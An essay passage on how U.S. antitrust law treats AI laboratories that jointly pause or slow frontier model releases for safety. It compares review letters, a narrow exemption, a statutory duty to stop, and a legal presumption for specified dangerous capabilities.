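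Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests, but laboratories have been slow to use it. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models already on sale. Felstead suggests that they may have feared regulators' attention if they shared unreleased ones, yet dangerous capabilities are likely to appear first in unreleased models. A competitor could also learn from the test results what is coming and roughly when. The laboratories could reduce that risk by giving the results to safety staff and keeping them from the managers who set release dates.

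Companies can also use joint research to hide a slowdown, as prosecutors alleged in the smog case. A genuine joint project should leave each partner free to do more research on its own and to release its results before the others are ready.

The act does not protect a pause, because it excludes agreements that restrict output. If the dangerous model will arrive before even a fast joint project can finish, A and B need a different rule.

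### Who would decide?

Lawmakers and officials could draw the line between a justified slowdown and a cartel in at least four ways. The table shows, for each, who would decide that a model is dangerous and whether the law would still presume that faster innovation is better.

| Rule | Who decides that the model is dangerous | The presumption |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance or a review letter | The companies, and officials if they investigate | Stays, though officials may choose not to enforce it |
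| Narrow exemption | Officials who approve the agreement | Does not apply to approved agreements |
| Duty to stop | Legislators set a threshold and a regulator applies it | Stays in antitrust law, but another law limits its reach |
| Presumption for named capabilities | Legislators write a list and a court applies it | Reversed for capabilities on the list |

### Guidance and review letters

In 2000, the Justice Department and the FTC issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which included "safety zones" for agreements they would ordinarily not challenge. They withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, calling them out of date. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, voted against the withdrawal, so his suspicion of exemptions may not extend to guidance.

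In February 2026, the two agencies opened a joint inquiry into new guidance. According to Felstead, several submissions asked them to protect joint safety work by AI laboratories. He wants the agencies to describe when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason. The old safety zones never covered agreements that are illegal per se, so they would not have helped A and B.

A company with a specific plan can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to sue. In 2000 the department told an electricity industry group that it would not challenge a plan to exchange information about cybersecurity. During the pandemic in 2020, the agencies promised to answer urgent requests within seven days. Reviews can otherwise take months, which is too slow for laboratories that need to pause next week. A and B could avoid this delay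 by getting a letter for a standing plan before they need to use it.

Here the evidence of danger comes mostly from the companies themselves. If they depart from what they described, the letter does not cover their conduct, but officials may not find out. The letter also does not bind private plaintiffs, state attorneys general or judges. Guidance might persuade a court to hear A and B's justification, but *Professional Engineers* would still limit which ones it could accept.

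In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust specialists whether competitors that slow AI development for safety reasons need special protection. The most common answer was that they need no exemption but that guidance would help. One expert noted that industries have often set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another preferred that AI be regulated before its release. A third warned that if officials started weighing safety against competition, people would ask them to weigh many other social goals too, which they have neither the authority nor the expertise to do.

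The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the panel and quoted seven answers without names, so the answers are a sample of informed opinion but a poor guide to how common each view is.

### A narrow exemption

Congress could instead make some pauses lawful. Felstead suggests amending the cooperative research act to allow restrictions on output that demonstrably reduce a risk. Each restriction would need a specific trigger, such as a newly discovered dangerous capability, and the process would have to be public, time-limited and open to review.

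He also points to the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, in which Congress let competitors exchange information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. That model would help laboratories warn one another about a dangerous capability. But Congress specifically excluded price fixing and exchanges about "future competitive planning" from that protection, and such planning very likely includes a list of planned release dates.

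Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on emergency supplies, is a better model for an actual slowdown. In 2020 federal officials used it to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. The Attorney General must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. Officials monitor the meetings and keep records, and a company loses its antitrust protection if a plaintiff proves that it acted in order to violate the antitrust laws.

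An exemption for AI could work the same way. A and B would bring their failed tests to officials, who would have independent evaluators repeat them before approving a pause. Officials who sat in on the companies' discussions could catch a pretext early, for instance if the discussion moved from hospital software to subscription prices. A broad exemption for "safety" would lose this oversight, because the companies would decide for themselves what counted as safety.

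The weak point is that officials could misjudge requests. Those who see any slowdown as an attempt to shut out competitors might refuse a justified request, while others might approve whatever the leading companies wanted. Several of the Chamber's experts also doubted that Congress would write a sensible exemption, and one thought agency guidance would be easier to correct if it turned out badly.

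### A duty to stop

Felstead's "cleanest solution" is for Congress to order developers to stop when a model crosses a specified danger threshold. A company that obeys the law is not conspiring with its competitors, so most of the antitrust problem disappears. The law would also bind careless developers that would not join a voluntary pause, at least within the United States.

Without legislation, official encouragement would not protect a slowdown agreement from antitrust law. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord in late September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. A similar accord on pace would not have protected the companies. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known of and approved their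 plan to buy up surplus gasoline. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity because they had not followed the procedure Congress had set for obtaining it.

Under a duty to stop, the evidence would be a test result. For example, a regulator might require a pause if outside evaluators found that a model could break into a well-defended hospital network. Relying on tests avoids much of the difficulty of predicting dangerous technologies years ahead. But someone has to update the tests as models improve, and evaluators need power as well as access. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that bank supervisors are effective only because serious government penalties back them up.

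Companies could use safety as a pretext earlier, while legislators are writing the law. If compliance costs $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it, but one with $500 million spends 10%. Large companies might therefore support expensive rules that do little for safety, as Ferguson feared. Legislators could limit this by basing the duty on what a model can do and having the government pay for small companies' tests.

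If another agency kept the most dangerous models off the market, as the FDA does with drugs, antitrust officials would not have to change their assumptions. The main problem is how long this could take to set up. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's slow-speaking tree. According to LawAI, a Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives negotiated intensely for months before they could propose the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a frontier AI safety bill.

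### A presumption for named dangers

Congress could also change the presumption itself, but only for a short list of capabilities, such as breaking into well-defended networks or helping someone make a deadly virus. If independent evaluators found that A's and B's unreleased models both had a listed capability, a court would presume that an agreement to hold those models back for up to 90 days was lawful. For every other product, including a chatbot not found to have one of these capabilities, the court would still treat an agreed delay as a harm.

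As with mergers that raise concentration too far, the presumption would be only a starting point, but here the plaintiff would have to disprove it. Subscribers could win by showing any of the following:

- Another developer already offered the same capability, so the delay protected nobody.
- The pause also covered models that had passed the tests.
- Nobody used the time to repair vulnerable systems or build safeguards.
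- Company records showed that managers had chosen the dates for commercial reasons.

The law could also remove the profit from pausing. If the laboratory that saved $3 billion on training had to spend that money on protective work, its $1 billion gain would become a $2 billion loss. A company that wanted a cartel would have no reason to join. Some companies with genuine concerns might also be unwilling to pay, so the rule could prevent some justified pauses.

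Evaluators would need to choose the tests, since a laboratory that wanted a pause could choose tests that its model would fail. If A's model failed and B's passed, only A would have to hold back, and B could sell its model. Under Alaga and Schuett's plan, B might have to pause too, but letting B sell while A waits gives both laboratories a commercial reason to make their models safer.

Judges probably could not create this rule on their own, because *Professional Engineers* leaves such exceptions to Congress. Legislators would also face lobbying over the list, and each addition would give companies another chance to delay a product that buyers want. The rule also would not cover a year-long pause in training, because there would be no new model to test. A and B would need an exemption for that pause or a law that required it.
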